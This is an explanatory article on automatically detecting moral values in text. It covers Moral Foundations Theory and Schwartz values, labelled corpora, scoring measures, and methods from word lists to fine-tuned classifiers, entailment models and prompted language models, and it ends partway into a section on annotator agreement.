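# Detecting moral values in text: how it is done, how well it holds up, and whether language models understand what they find

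## What moral content is and how detection is scored

Moral value detection means identifying which moral values a text expresses. The text may be a social media post, a news article, a political argument or an answer from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language). Social scientists want to measure moral language because it is associated with behaviour they study. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, lists charitable giving, violent protest and the spread of messages among the examples. Nobody can read several million posts by hand, so researchers use detectors, which are methods that take a text and return the values in it. They range from simple word lists to large language models given instructions.

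Moral content here means whatever in a text expresses a moral value, appeals to one or condemns the breach of one. Detection identifies which value a text expresses, not whether its writer holds that value or is right. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) gives the post "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" as an example of loyalty. The post would still appeal to loyalty if a campaign worker with no feelings about the army had written it, or if a pacifist thought it badly mistaken.

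The gap between words and convictions may be especially wide for loyalty and authority. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study that compared people's Facebook updates with their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. People with stronger concerns about care, fairness and purity used more of the matching words, but the study found no such link for loyalty or authority. Detecting a value in a text also doesn't show whether the writer is right. The same distinctions apply when a language model does the reading. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compares models on how well they name the value in a situation, and leaves aside what the models prefer and whether the situation is morally acceptable.

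In practice, annotators, the people who read texts and mark the values in them, cannot ignore the writer altogether. Hoover and colleagues trained theirs to go by explicit signals and to guess at intentions only when the guess was easy to defend. A purely literal reading fails because someone who wants to "MURDER THAT DOG" for being too cute is not talking about harm. Some posts also don't make clear which value is involved. "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible" is a moral statement, but it probably concerns fairness if a secular liberal wrote it and purity if a conservative Christian did.

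### The moral foundations

Most work on detection takes its list of values from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. They hold that moral judgement rests largely on quick intuitions, and that these fall into a few kinds, called foundations, with separate evolutionary origins. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice side. The example posts below come from Skorski and Landowska.

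| Foundation | Virtue side | Vice side | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, protecting others from suffering | Harm, cruelty | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | Justice, rights, equal treatment | Cheating, exploitation | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group, sacrifice for it | Betrayal, desertion | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
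| Authority | Respect for law, tradition and legitimate leaders | Subversion, disorder | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Keeping the body and sacred things undefiled | Degradation, contamination | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

Each moral foundation has a virtue side and a vice side, and a text about either can count, so a furious post about a traitor counts under loyalty. Many studies merge the two sides into one label. Hoover and colleagues kept them separate, arguing that a demand to end suffering is not the same as a call for compassion. Their labels still do not record whether the writer approves. One of their coding examples is a line by someone who wants "to be anarchy", which they label as subversion even though the writer is in favor of anarchy.

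Some moral language fits none of the five foundations. Someone who says "John is a good man" praises John without saying what is good about him. Philosophers call words like "good" thin, in contrast to thick words like "cruel" or "disloyal". Trager and colleagues gave thin morality its own label, and it was the most common moral label in their Reddit comments, with 2,414 cases compared with 2,032 for care. A detector with labels only for the foundations will either miss these comments or misclassify them.

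Psychologists dispute this list, and its defenders have revised it. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024) notes that a later version added a pair for liberty and oppression. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to merit). Among the critics, Kurt Gray and other defenders of harm-based accounts argue that moral judgement comes down to perceived harm, so a complaint about impurity is a complaint about a less obvious kind of harm. Another critic, Oliver Scott Curry, bases his theory of morality as cooperation on the recurring problems of living together, and derives from them moral values such as helping kin, returning favours and respecting property.

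Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built a word list based on Curry's theory and compared it with older lists in ten analyses of texts including news media, presidential speeches and films. The new list did better in most cases. Curry co-wrote the paper, which calls for some caution, though two of his co-authors had helped build one of the competing lists. A better word list is also weak evidence for a theory, because a list's quality depends on who chose the words and from which texts, as well as on the categories.

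Because of this dispute, a moral label always depends on the theory used to assign it. When Trager and colleagues adopted the split version of fairness, they revisited some older labels. One tweet, which reported that a crowd in Baltimore was chanting "No justice, no peace", went from non-moral to proportionality.

### The Schwartz circle

The other common list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and it covers more than morality. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. The table lists the values in circular order, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction.

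| Value | Goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
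| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order reflects what happens when people act on their values. Pursuing personal success often brings status, so achievement and power are neighbours. It also tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies across the circle from benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation lies opposite tradition. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People in those samples differed a good deal in which values they ranked highest, but the pattern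 of compatible and conflicting values was much the same.

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of choice. Schwartz has compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. It separates freedom of thought from freedom of action, for instance, and splits universalism into concern for all people, care for nature and tolerance. It also adds humility and "face", meaning the protection of one's public image. A test with 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer division, with less support for a few details of the values' order around the circle. The extra detail can matter. In earlier data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to see immigration as harmful, whereas concern for personal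 security did not predict this view.

The moral foundations do not map neatly onto Schwartz's ten values. Hedonism and power are motives, and a text can express them without making any claim about right and wrong. The post about the troops, meanwhile, does not clearly fit any of the ten values. A reader might choose security, because armies protect the nation, or benevolence, because the post calls for devotion to one's own side. Some values are also closer to each other than others, so mistaking tradition for conformity is a smaller error than mistaking it for stimulation, but a score that counts only exact matches treats both errors the same.

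### Three English corpora

Researchers score detectors against texts that people have labelled, and three English collections, or corpora, dominate work on the moral foundations. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (Hoover et al., 2020) contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests after the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set of tweets from research on hate speech. Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training, with at least three labelling each tweet. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side and two on the conservative side.

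The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, from the same university, contains 16,123 comments from 12 forums. The forums cover US politics, French politics and everyday life, and include one where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months and picked five to do most of the annotation, partly for how well they agreed with the others. Each comment again had at least three annotators. They did not see the post it replied to, so some comments they marked as unclear would have been clear to the forum's users.

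In both corpora, the reference label, which is the answer a detector is scored against, is usually a majority vote. A value counts as present if at least half of a text's annotators marked it. How far to trust the vote when annotators disagree is a large, separate question.

The news collection works differently. It consists of the annotations behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), a word list for news text. Skorski and Landowska count 54,867 text segments from about 8,000 news documents by outlets such as CNN, Fox News and *The Washington Post*, with 73,001 annotations from 654 members of the public whom the researchers recruited online. That comes to about 1.3 annotations per segment, against 3.8 per tweet and 3.4 per Reddit comment in the versions of the corpora that they used. For each article, an annotator received one of the five foundations at random and highlighted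 the passages that seemed to reflect it. An unmarked passage may therefore be free of moral content, or it may have moral content that nobody had the task of looking for. (The versions differ slightly from the original papers. Skorski and Landowska have 33,686 tweets and 17,885 Reddit comments, and they list 23 Twitter annotators instead of 13.)

Both social media corpora oversample moral language because it is too rare for a random sample to capture enough of it. Hoover and colleagues first scored tweets by how close their words were in meaning to a short list of moral words. For each topic, they took the 500 top-scoring tweets for each of the ten virtues and vices, and added 500 with unremarkable scores. Trager and colleagues aimed to draw half of their comments from the top five per cent on a similar score. Even so, 10,220 of their comments, or 63 per cent, ended up as non-moral. The share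 must be even higher on the platforms themselves, which affects how well a detector's scores carry over to ordinary use.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts for loyalty, and 100 of them express it according to the reference labels. The detector finds 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Detector reports loyalty | Detector reports no loyalty | Total |
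|---|---|---|---|
| Text expresses loyalty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Text does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The standard measures all come from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right: 80 / 170 = 0.47.
- Recall is the share of the loyalty texts that it finds: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- The false negative rate is the share of the loyalty texts that it misses: 20 / 100 = 0.20, or one minus recall.
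- The false positive rate is the share of the other texts that it wrongly flags: 90 / 900 = 0.10.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) = 0.59.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of the other texts that it rightly leaves alone: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is 0.89 here. It is a poor measure for rare values, since a detector that never reported loyalty would score 0.90. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and its F1 would be zero because it would find no cases of loyalty.

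The same detector on the same texts has an F1 of 0.59, which looks mediocre, and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which looks good, because the two measures treat its 90 false alarms differently. Balanced accuracy counts them as a share of the 900 texts without loyalty, which is only 10%. F1 depends on precision, which counts them as a share of the 170 texts the detector flagged, which is more than half. F1 also ignores the 810 texts that the detector correctly left unflagged. The gap between the two measures grows as the value becomes rarer. The next table shows this by changing only the number of loyalty texts, with recall fixed at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.10.

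| Loyalty texts per 1,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 32 | 96 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The lower three rows are close to real cases. In the Twitter corpus, the label for loyalty as a virtue applies to about 10 per cent of the Black Lives Matter tweets and to just under 1 per cent of the hate speech set. In the Reddit corpus, loyalty appears in 598 comments, or 3.7 per cent.

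When a value is rare, a model can have a high balanced accuracy even though most of its reports of that value are wrong. Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and report a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent for loyalty on Reddit, based on a false negative rate of 8.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 19.5 per cent. If loyalty were as rare as it is under the majority vote, only about 15 per cent of the model's loyalty reports would be right. The true share is probably higher, because they did not use the majority vote as their standard and their own method may well count more comments as expressing loyalty.

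Researchers who study several values usually combine the scores. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each value, so purity, with 323 Reddit comments, counts as much as care, with 2,032. Micro-F1 is calculated after pooling the counts for all values, so the common values dominate. In tasks where a detector must pick a single value, as in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the main score is often the share of texts for which its first choice matches the reference label.

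Which measure matters most depends on the use. Someone collecting examples of loyalty for a person to check can accept low precision if recall is high. False alarms are much more serious for someone comparing how often loyalty comes up in two places. The detector above would flag 170 of every 1,000 texts from a source where 100 express loyalty, and 107 of every 1,000 from a source where 10 do. Loyalty is ten times as common in the first source, but the raw counts would make it seem only 1.6 times as common.

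## How detectors work: word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

Published detectors of moral values mostly work in one of five ways. They count words from a list, compare word vectors, apply a classifier trained on labelled texts, test whether a statement about a text follows from it, or put a question to a large language model. Two short sentences bring out the differences:

- "They let the dog suffer all night."
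- "They left the dog in the snow all night."

Most readers would say that both sentences concern care. One contains the word "suffer", which makes this plain. The snow sentence has no moral word, so readers have to know that dogs can freeze to recognize this. "Ice cream sales suffer in winter" contains the moral word but doesn't concern care.

### Word lists

The oldest detectors are word lists, also called moral foundations dictionaries. Each list assigns words to foundations, and a program counts the matches in a text. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the three lists that researchers use most.

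| List | Size | How the words were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) | 325 entries, or 591 words once word stems are written out | Psychologists compiled them |
| MFD 2.0 (2019) | 2,104 words | Psychologists wrote a core list, a program proposed similar words, and the psychologists accepted or rejected each one |
| Extended MFD, or eMFD (2021) | 3,270 words | Members of the public highlighted moral passages in news articles |

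For the MFD and MFD 2.0, the score of a text for a foundation is the share of its words that the list assigns to that foundation:

score = words listed under the foundation / all words in the text

All three lists include "suffer" under care. If it is the only match, "They let the dog suffer all night" scores 1/7 = 0.14 for care and zero for everything else. The snow sentence scores 0/9 = 0. The ice cream sentence scores 1/6 = 0.17, which is higher for care than either sentence about the dog.

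The eMFD replaces the yes-or-no listing with weights. When annotators had the task of finding care, they highlighted "suffer" 32 per cent of the times they came across it, so its weight for care is 0.32. Every word in the list has a weight for each of the five foundations. Malik and colleagues also relied on crowd annotation for their list based on Curry's theory. The score of a text is the average weight of the words that match:

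score = sum of the matching words' weights for the foundation / number of matching words

If "suffer" is again the only match, the care score is 0.32 for the dog example, the ice cream example and even a 140-word post, because unmatched words do not enter the formula.

The eMFD matches many ordinary words. Almost 90 per cent of its entries are in neither of the older lists, and the words with the highest weights for care include "pocket" and "drivers" as well as "tortured" and "cruel". In 6,800 Reddit posts about family, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between post length and the number of eMFD matches, so the list apparently matches a fairly constant share of any English prose. The snow sentence could therefore get a care score above zero, but the score would depend on which news stories its everyday words had appeared in, not on the dog's night outdoors.

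Word lists are fast, need no training and show exactly which words produced a score. Researchers can also adapt them to other languages. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, a comparison of English and Japanese tweets, used a 718-term Japanese version of the original MFD.

The faults of word lists are just as easy to inspect. MFD 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified", although a program can get around this by reducing words to their base form. It also contains "bully", which is occasionally an adjective meaning "excellent". In one long Reddit post, a writer explained why they had given up on a sister addicted to methamphetamine. MFD 2.0 flagged the post for authority because of a single word, "refuses". The list also puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts that mention a mother score higher for care whatever they say about her.

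Some listed words even count against the foundation they are assigned to. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model that predicted human labels from the words in MFD 2.0. The model gave "disease", which all three lists assign to sanctity, a negative weight for sanctity. For fairness, it gave "steal" a strongly positive weight and "stealing" a negative one. Some of this is probably noise from rare words, but the results suggest that expert judgement about a word is an unreliable guide to how people use it.

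These errors can change the conclusions of a study. Earlier research used MFD 2.0 to analyze posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trained classifier and found only loyalty to be prominent in those posts.

A word list detects only whether a word is present, not which sense it has or who did what to whom. A longer list would not solve the problem of the snow sentence, because adding "snow" under care would flag every weather report that mentions snow.

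### Word vectors

An embedding assigns each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Researchers describe a foundation with a few seed words. For care, Nguyen and colleagues used "kindness", "compassion", "nurture", "empathy", "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm". The method then has three steps:

1. Average the vectors of the seed words to get a vector *c* for the foundation.
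2. Average the vectors of all the words in the text to get a vector *d* for the text.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: (*c* · *d*) / (|*c*| |*d*|).

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the text is closer to the foundation. "They let the dog suffer all night" contains a seed word, which moves its average towards care. Unlike a word list, the method would also respond similarly to "agony", even though "agony" is not a seed. The snow sentence moves little towards care because its vectors concern weather, pets and time. "Suffer" has the same effect in the ice cream sentence as in the dog sentence, because each word has one fixed vector regardless of context. Averaging also discards word order, so "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" get identical scores.

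Nguyen and colleagues tested this method with vectors of 200 numbers trained on Twitter text. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random text with the value higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Similarity to seed words scored 0.51 to 0.59, below all three word lists.

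The test was somewhat harsh because texts in the Twitter and Reddit corpora had been selected as likely to be moral using a similar measure, so many of those without a given value still resembled the seed words. This cannot fully explain the method's poor results, because it also came last on news sentences, which were not chosen this way.

Vectors are much more useful when a program learns from labelled examples how to classify them. The same team turned each text into a vector with a newer embedding that takes whole sentences into account, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on those vectors. Its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.81.

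### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier starts with a language model that has already learned general patterns of English, and training on labelled examples adjusts the model itself to suit one task. Each word's vector now depends on the rest of the text, so "left" has a different vector in "left the dog in the snow" than in "left the office early".

Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built, processes a text as follows:

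1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at each end.
2. The tokens pass through the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Each layer updates every token's vector using the others.
3. The final vector of the opening marker, 768 numbers long, represents the whole text. A small network turns it into two numbers, *a* for "value present" and *b* for "value absent".
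4. A function called softmax converts these into a probability that the value is present: e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).
5. The detector reports the value if this probability reaches a chosen threshold.

During training, a program compares the model's probability for each example with the reference label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Mformer consists of five separately trained models, one for each foundation, and each of the dog sentences goes through all five.

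A classifier of this kind can in principle recognise the snow sentence if it has learned to associate such situations with care. It can also learn that "suffer" means something else next to "sales". One of the Reddit comments that Mformer scored highest for fairness, at 0.99, complains about money "taxed when it was earned, taxed when it was given" and taxed again when spent, but contains no obvious word for justice. The model may have picked up the complaint about paying repeatedly, or it may have learned that comments about tax usually concern fairness, and the score alone doesn't show which.

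The labels also determine what a classifier can find, since it has no output for a value outside its training scheme and it learns the annotators' conventions. Nguyen and colleagues pooled the Twitter, Reddit and news collections into 87,135 texts and counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, reasoning that annotators are more likely to overlook a value than to invent one. This rule produces many more positive labels than a majority vote. Under it, loyalty appears in 11 per cent of the Reddit comments, compared with about 3 per cent for Bulla and colleagues, who applied a majority vote to a smaller selection of the comments. Mformer therefore estimates something closer to whether any of the annotators would see loyalty in a text than whether most of them would.

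Mformer reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the moral foundation, on texts held back from training. Tweets were easiest, with an AUC of 0.91 for authority, and news sentences were hardest, at 0.71 to 0.75. The news labels are rougher because a sentence counted as positive if it overlapped at all with a highlighted passage.

The threshold is a separate choice, and it can determine how common a value seems to be. In a study of arguments on Reddit, Nguyen and colleagues assigned each foundation to the 20 per cent of posts with the highest scores for it, accepting that they would miss cases in order to get high precision. This made all five foundations equally common across the posts. The method can therefore show whether loyalty is more frequent among critics than defenders of a post's author, but not whether loyalty is more frequent than care.

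In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa with 110 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each virtue and each vice, so one model detects care and another detects harm. Their training data combined 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. For the tweets and Reddit comments, they used the annotators' majority vote as the label. Because any given value is absent from most texts, they gave more weight to errors on the rarer class during training.

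One version of MoralBERT adds adversarial training to keep the model from relying on the style of Twitter or Reddit. A second output predicts which platform a text came from, and training adjusts the shared part of the model to make that prediction harder. The next table compares this version with three alternatives on texts from the same platforms as the training data. The scores are F1 for texts that express the value.

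| Value | Word list (MoralStrength) | Word vectors with a trained classifier | GPT-4, zero-shot | MoralBERT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Cheating | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Degradation | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average of all ten | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Preniqi and colleagues report that MoralBERT's F1 is between 11 and 32 per cent higher than that of the alternatives. These figures are percentage points, and the range combines two measures. On the measure in the table, MoralBERT leads GPT-4 by 17 points, the word list by 22 and the word vectors by 32. The 11-point lead, also over GPT-4, comes from a measure that averages in the F1 for texts *without* the value. The gaps are smaller on that measure because every method does fairly well on those texts.

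Results for individual values differed from the average. GPT-4 was only five points behind on purity, and the word list narrowly did best on degradation, perhaps because people tend to express disgust with a recognisable set of words.

Part of MoralBERT's lead may also come from the labels. The Reddit corpus does not separate virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues separated them using an automatic measure of positive and negative tone. A classifier trained on these labels can learn that convention, but GPT-4's instructions did not mention it. The result dates from 2024 and covers only one prompt and a model that newer ones have long surpassed. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, also found fine-tuned classifiers ahead of prompted models on Twitter and Reddit data, but later work by Skorski and Landowska shows that such rankings depend on how a study treats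 disagreement among annotators. They also depend on whether the classifier was trained on similar text. MoralBERT lost its lead over GPT-4 on a platform that was missing from its training data.

### Entailment

Collecting thousands of labels is expensive, and two overlapping groups of Italian researchers tried to avoid it by reusing a model trained for another task, natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The model assigns a probability to each of these three answers. For zero-shot detection, the text serves as the premise and a statement about a value as the hypothesis.

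Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering Values*, applied this idea to the moral foundations with BART-large, a 2019 model trained on general inference examples. They paired each tweet with the name of each value and kept the values that scored at least 0.90, comparing entailment with contradiction. Bulla and colleagues later revised the procedure. For the snow sentence, it would run like this:

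1. The premise is "They left the dog in the snow all night."
2. The hypothesis is "This text conveys the moral values of harm." Nine more hypotheses name the other virtues and vices.
3. The model returns scores for entailment (*E*), neutrality (*N*) and contradiction (*C*) for each hypothesis.
4. The program ignores *C* and computes *E* / (*E* + *N*).
5. It keeps every value whose result is 0.50 or more. If there is none, it marks the text as non-moral.

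Bulla and colleagues compared entailment with neutrality because they wanted to identify texts with no moral content. They considered contradiction redundant, since the opposite of each virtue is already among the labels. However, ignoring contradiction means that the program can keep a value even when contradiction scores far higher than entailment. If the scores for a hypothesis are *E* = 0.06, *N* = 0.04 and *C* = 0.90, the program calculates 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60 and keeps the value. Comparing entailment with contradiction would give about 0.06, and the program would reject it.

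An entailment model has learned to connect events with their implications, so it could in principle infer harm from a sentence about a dog in the snow. But harm does not strictly follow from the sentence, since the dog might be a husky with a warm kennel, and a model that separates what must be true from what may be true may answer "neutral". The model is also given only the name of each foundation, so it has to rely on the everyday meanings of words like "authority" and "purity" rather than what Moral Foundations Theory means by them.

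On 6,075 tweets, the 2022 version found 80 per cent of the cases of harm, but only 30 per cent of its reports of harm were right. Asprino and colleagues then added a description of the tweet's emotion to the premise, such as a sentence saying the tweet was about joy. For care, precision rose from 0.29 to 0.51 while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.36, which left F1 almost unchanged.

They also built a detector that translates a sentence into a graph of linked concepts and looks up which concepts a database connects with moral values. It reached about the same overall F1 as the entailment method, 45 per cent, and it records which concept led it to report each value. Like a word list, it can use only the connections already in its database, but it is more flexible because it can distinguish senses of a word.

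The version by Bulla and colleagues did especially badly on fairness. In three parts of the Reddit corpus, its F1 for fairness was 0.18, 0.17 and 0.05, compared with 0.42, 0.41 and 0.33 for GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020 that they prompted directly. The overall scores were similar: 0.62, 0.58 and 0.69 for entailment, and 0.66, 0.59 and 0.69 for GPT-3. The overall score weights each label by its frequency, and about three quarters of the labels in the French politics comments are "non-moral", so a detector that recognises non-moral comments can score well overall even if it misses nearly all the comments labelled as fairness.

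### Prompted models

Prompting a large language model also requires no labelled examples. The researcher writes an instruction, inserts the text and reads the answer. Bulla and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a sentence had moral content and, if so, which foundations it reflected. Chen and colleagues compared two simpler prompt designs, mainly using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one, they asked about a single foundation at a time, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the other, which they called all@once, they listed the five foundations and asked for five digits in a fixed format.

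With the all@once prompt, a good answer to the snow sentence would be 1 for care and 0 for the rest. The model can use anything it has learned about dogs, cold, neglect and Moral Foundations Theory. It can also recognise that "suffer" has no moral meaning when applied to ice cream sales. In principle, this method is the least limited of the five in what it can take from a text. However, it has no information about how a particular group of annotators decided borderline cases unless the prompt supplies it.

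Language models produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and Chen and colleagues used these probabilities to turn the model's answer of 1 or 0 into a score that shows how close the decision was. In their worked example, the model answers 1 for sanctity. The log probabilities are −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0", which correspond to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a score of about 0.70. If the alternative digit is not among the 20 likeliest tokens, the score becomes exactly 1 or 0. Researchers can use these scores to set a threshold or compute an AUC, but only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. DeepSeek's interface did not, so Chen and colleagues could use only the yes-or-no answers of its V3 model.

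Asking about all the foundations together (the all@once prompt) worked better than asking about them one at a time. On Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. To find out why, Chen and colleagues asked about one foundation at a time again, but gave the model the all@once answers for the other four. This recovered most of the gain. F1 for care, for example, rose from 0.35 to about 0.58. Having the other answers seems to help the model decide which foundation fits best, though some of the improvement may come from passing on a better prompt's judgements.

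Fine-tuned classifiers show the reverse pattern. Preniqi and colleagues got much weaker results from a single model that predicted all the values at once, and a shared version of Mformer had an AUC 11 to 19 per cent lower than the five separate models. This is possibly because a classifier learns the boundary of each value from thousands of examples, and combining the tasks makes it compromise between those boundaries. A prompted model has no such examples, so the list of alternatives gives it at least a rough idea of where one value ends and another begins.

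Other additions to the prompt did surprisingly little for the moral foundations:

- **Definitions.** A paragraph on each foundation brought no significant improvement.
- **Examples.** Neither did labelled examples from the three corpora.
- **Word lists.** Adding relevant words from the dictionaries helped in some cases and hurt in others.
- **Reasons.** Asking the model to give a reason before each digit made the results significantly worse.

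Chen and colleagues conclude from the last result that detecting moral content may not require analytical reasoning. Their examples suggest another explanation, because the sample reasons they offer mostly link a word to a foundation. One assigns a comment about French voters to sanctity because it mentions "evil", which "is linked to Degradation". A model that imitated this style would work much like a word list. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reasoning in general, and it does not cover the newer models that reason at length before they answer.

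The choice of model mattered more than these additions. The next table gives the AUC for each model on the Reddit corpus with the all@once prompt.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
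| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but was clearly better only for loyalty, so size alone evidently does not explain the differences. The DeepSeek model often wrote paragraphs when the prompt asked for digits, which partly explains its low scores. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and the table cannot show how much better a current model would do.

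Rephrasing the instruction or reordering the foundations changed the AUC by only about 0.01. But AUC measures only how texts rank against each other. If a prompt made the model more likely to answer yes for every text, the AUC could stay the same while false alarms increased. The all@once prompt might well have this effect, since it describes every text as "morality-related" even though most of the Reddit comments are not.

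### One prompt for several theories

A researcher can switch a prompted model to another theory just by changing the list of values in the prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier would need a new set of labelled texts. MoVa uses this flexibility to bring together 16 datasets, three of them questionnaires, under four theories: Moral Foundations Theory, the Schwartz values, Curry's morality as cooperation, and Common Morality, a set of ten rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive" from the philosopher Bernard Gert.

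The prompt also worked reasonably well for liberty, a foundation that was not on Chen and colleagues' original list. They tested it on short descriptions of wrongdoing, each written by psychologists to illustrate one foundation, and GPT-4o-mini made only one error. But these descriptions are much clearer than ordinary posts.

Definitions were more useful for a less familiar theory. Chen and colleagues applied Curry's seven kinds of cooperation to 2,436 paragraphs from descriptions of societies around the world. The prompt with definitions had the best F1 for four of the seven, the plain prompt for two, and an older method based on word frequencies for one. The model's training data probably contained less about Curry's theory than about the moral foundations, so the definitions added information. Because most of the seven appear in fewer than 5 per cent of the paragraphs, Chen and colleagues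 flagged the 5 per cent with the highest scores for each. Choosing this cutoff requires a rough idea of how common a value is, which someone studying new texts may not have.

They also ran the prompt on psychologists' questionnaires for measuring people's values. Each item is supposed to measure one value, and the model always detected it. But it also detected at least one other value in 17 of the 40 items on a Schwartz values questionnaire. On the moral foundations questionnaire, an item stating that laws should above all treat everyone fairly scored 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign that such items may measure two things at once.

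It could equally be a fault of the detector, in which case the second report is a false alarm. The prompt asks whether a text "involves" a foundation, and an item about government and laws involves authority even if it doesn't appeal to obedience.

In other cases the reference label looks doubtful. GPT-4o-mini labeled the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" with liberty, but the annotators had not, so the answer counted as an error.

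## What counts as the right answer when readers disagree

A detector's answer is judged against a reference label, but annotators often disagree about what that label should be. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, measured how much annotators disagreed about each text in three collections. More than half of the tweets in the Twitter corpus showed medium to high disagreement. In one, the writer asks men to remind Donald Trump "what respect and integrity mean". Two annotators labeled it care and one labeled it fairness. Someone has to decide whether the tweet expresses fairness before a detector can be scored on it.

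### How far annotators agree

Skorski and Landowska measured agreement in the three English corpora with PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For a yes-or-no label, this is twice the share of matching answers, minus one. A score of 1 means two annotators always agree, and 0 means they agree half the time.
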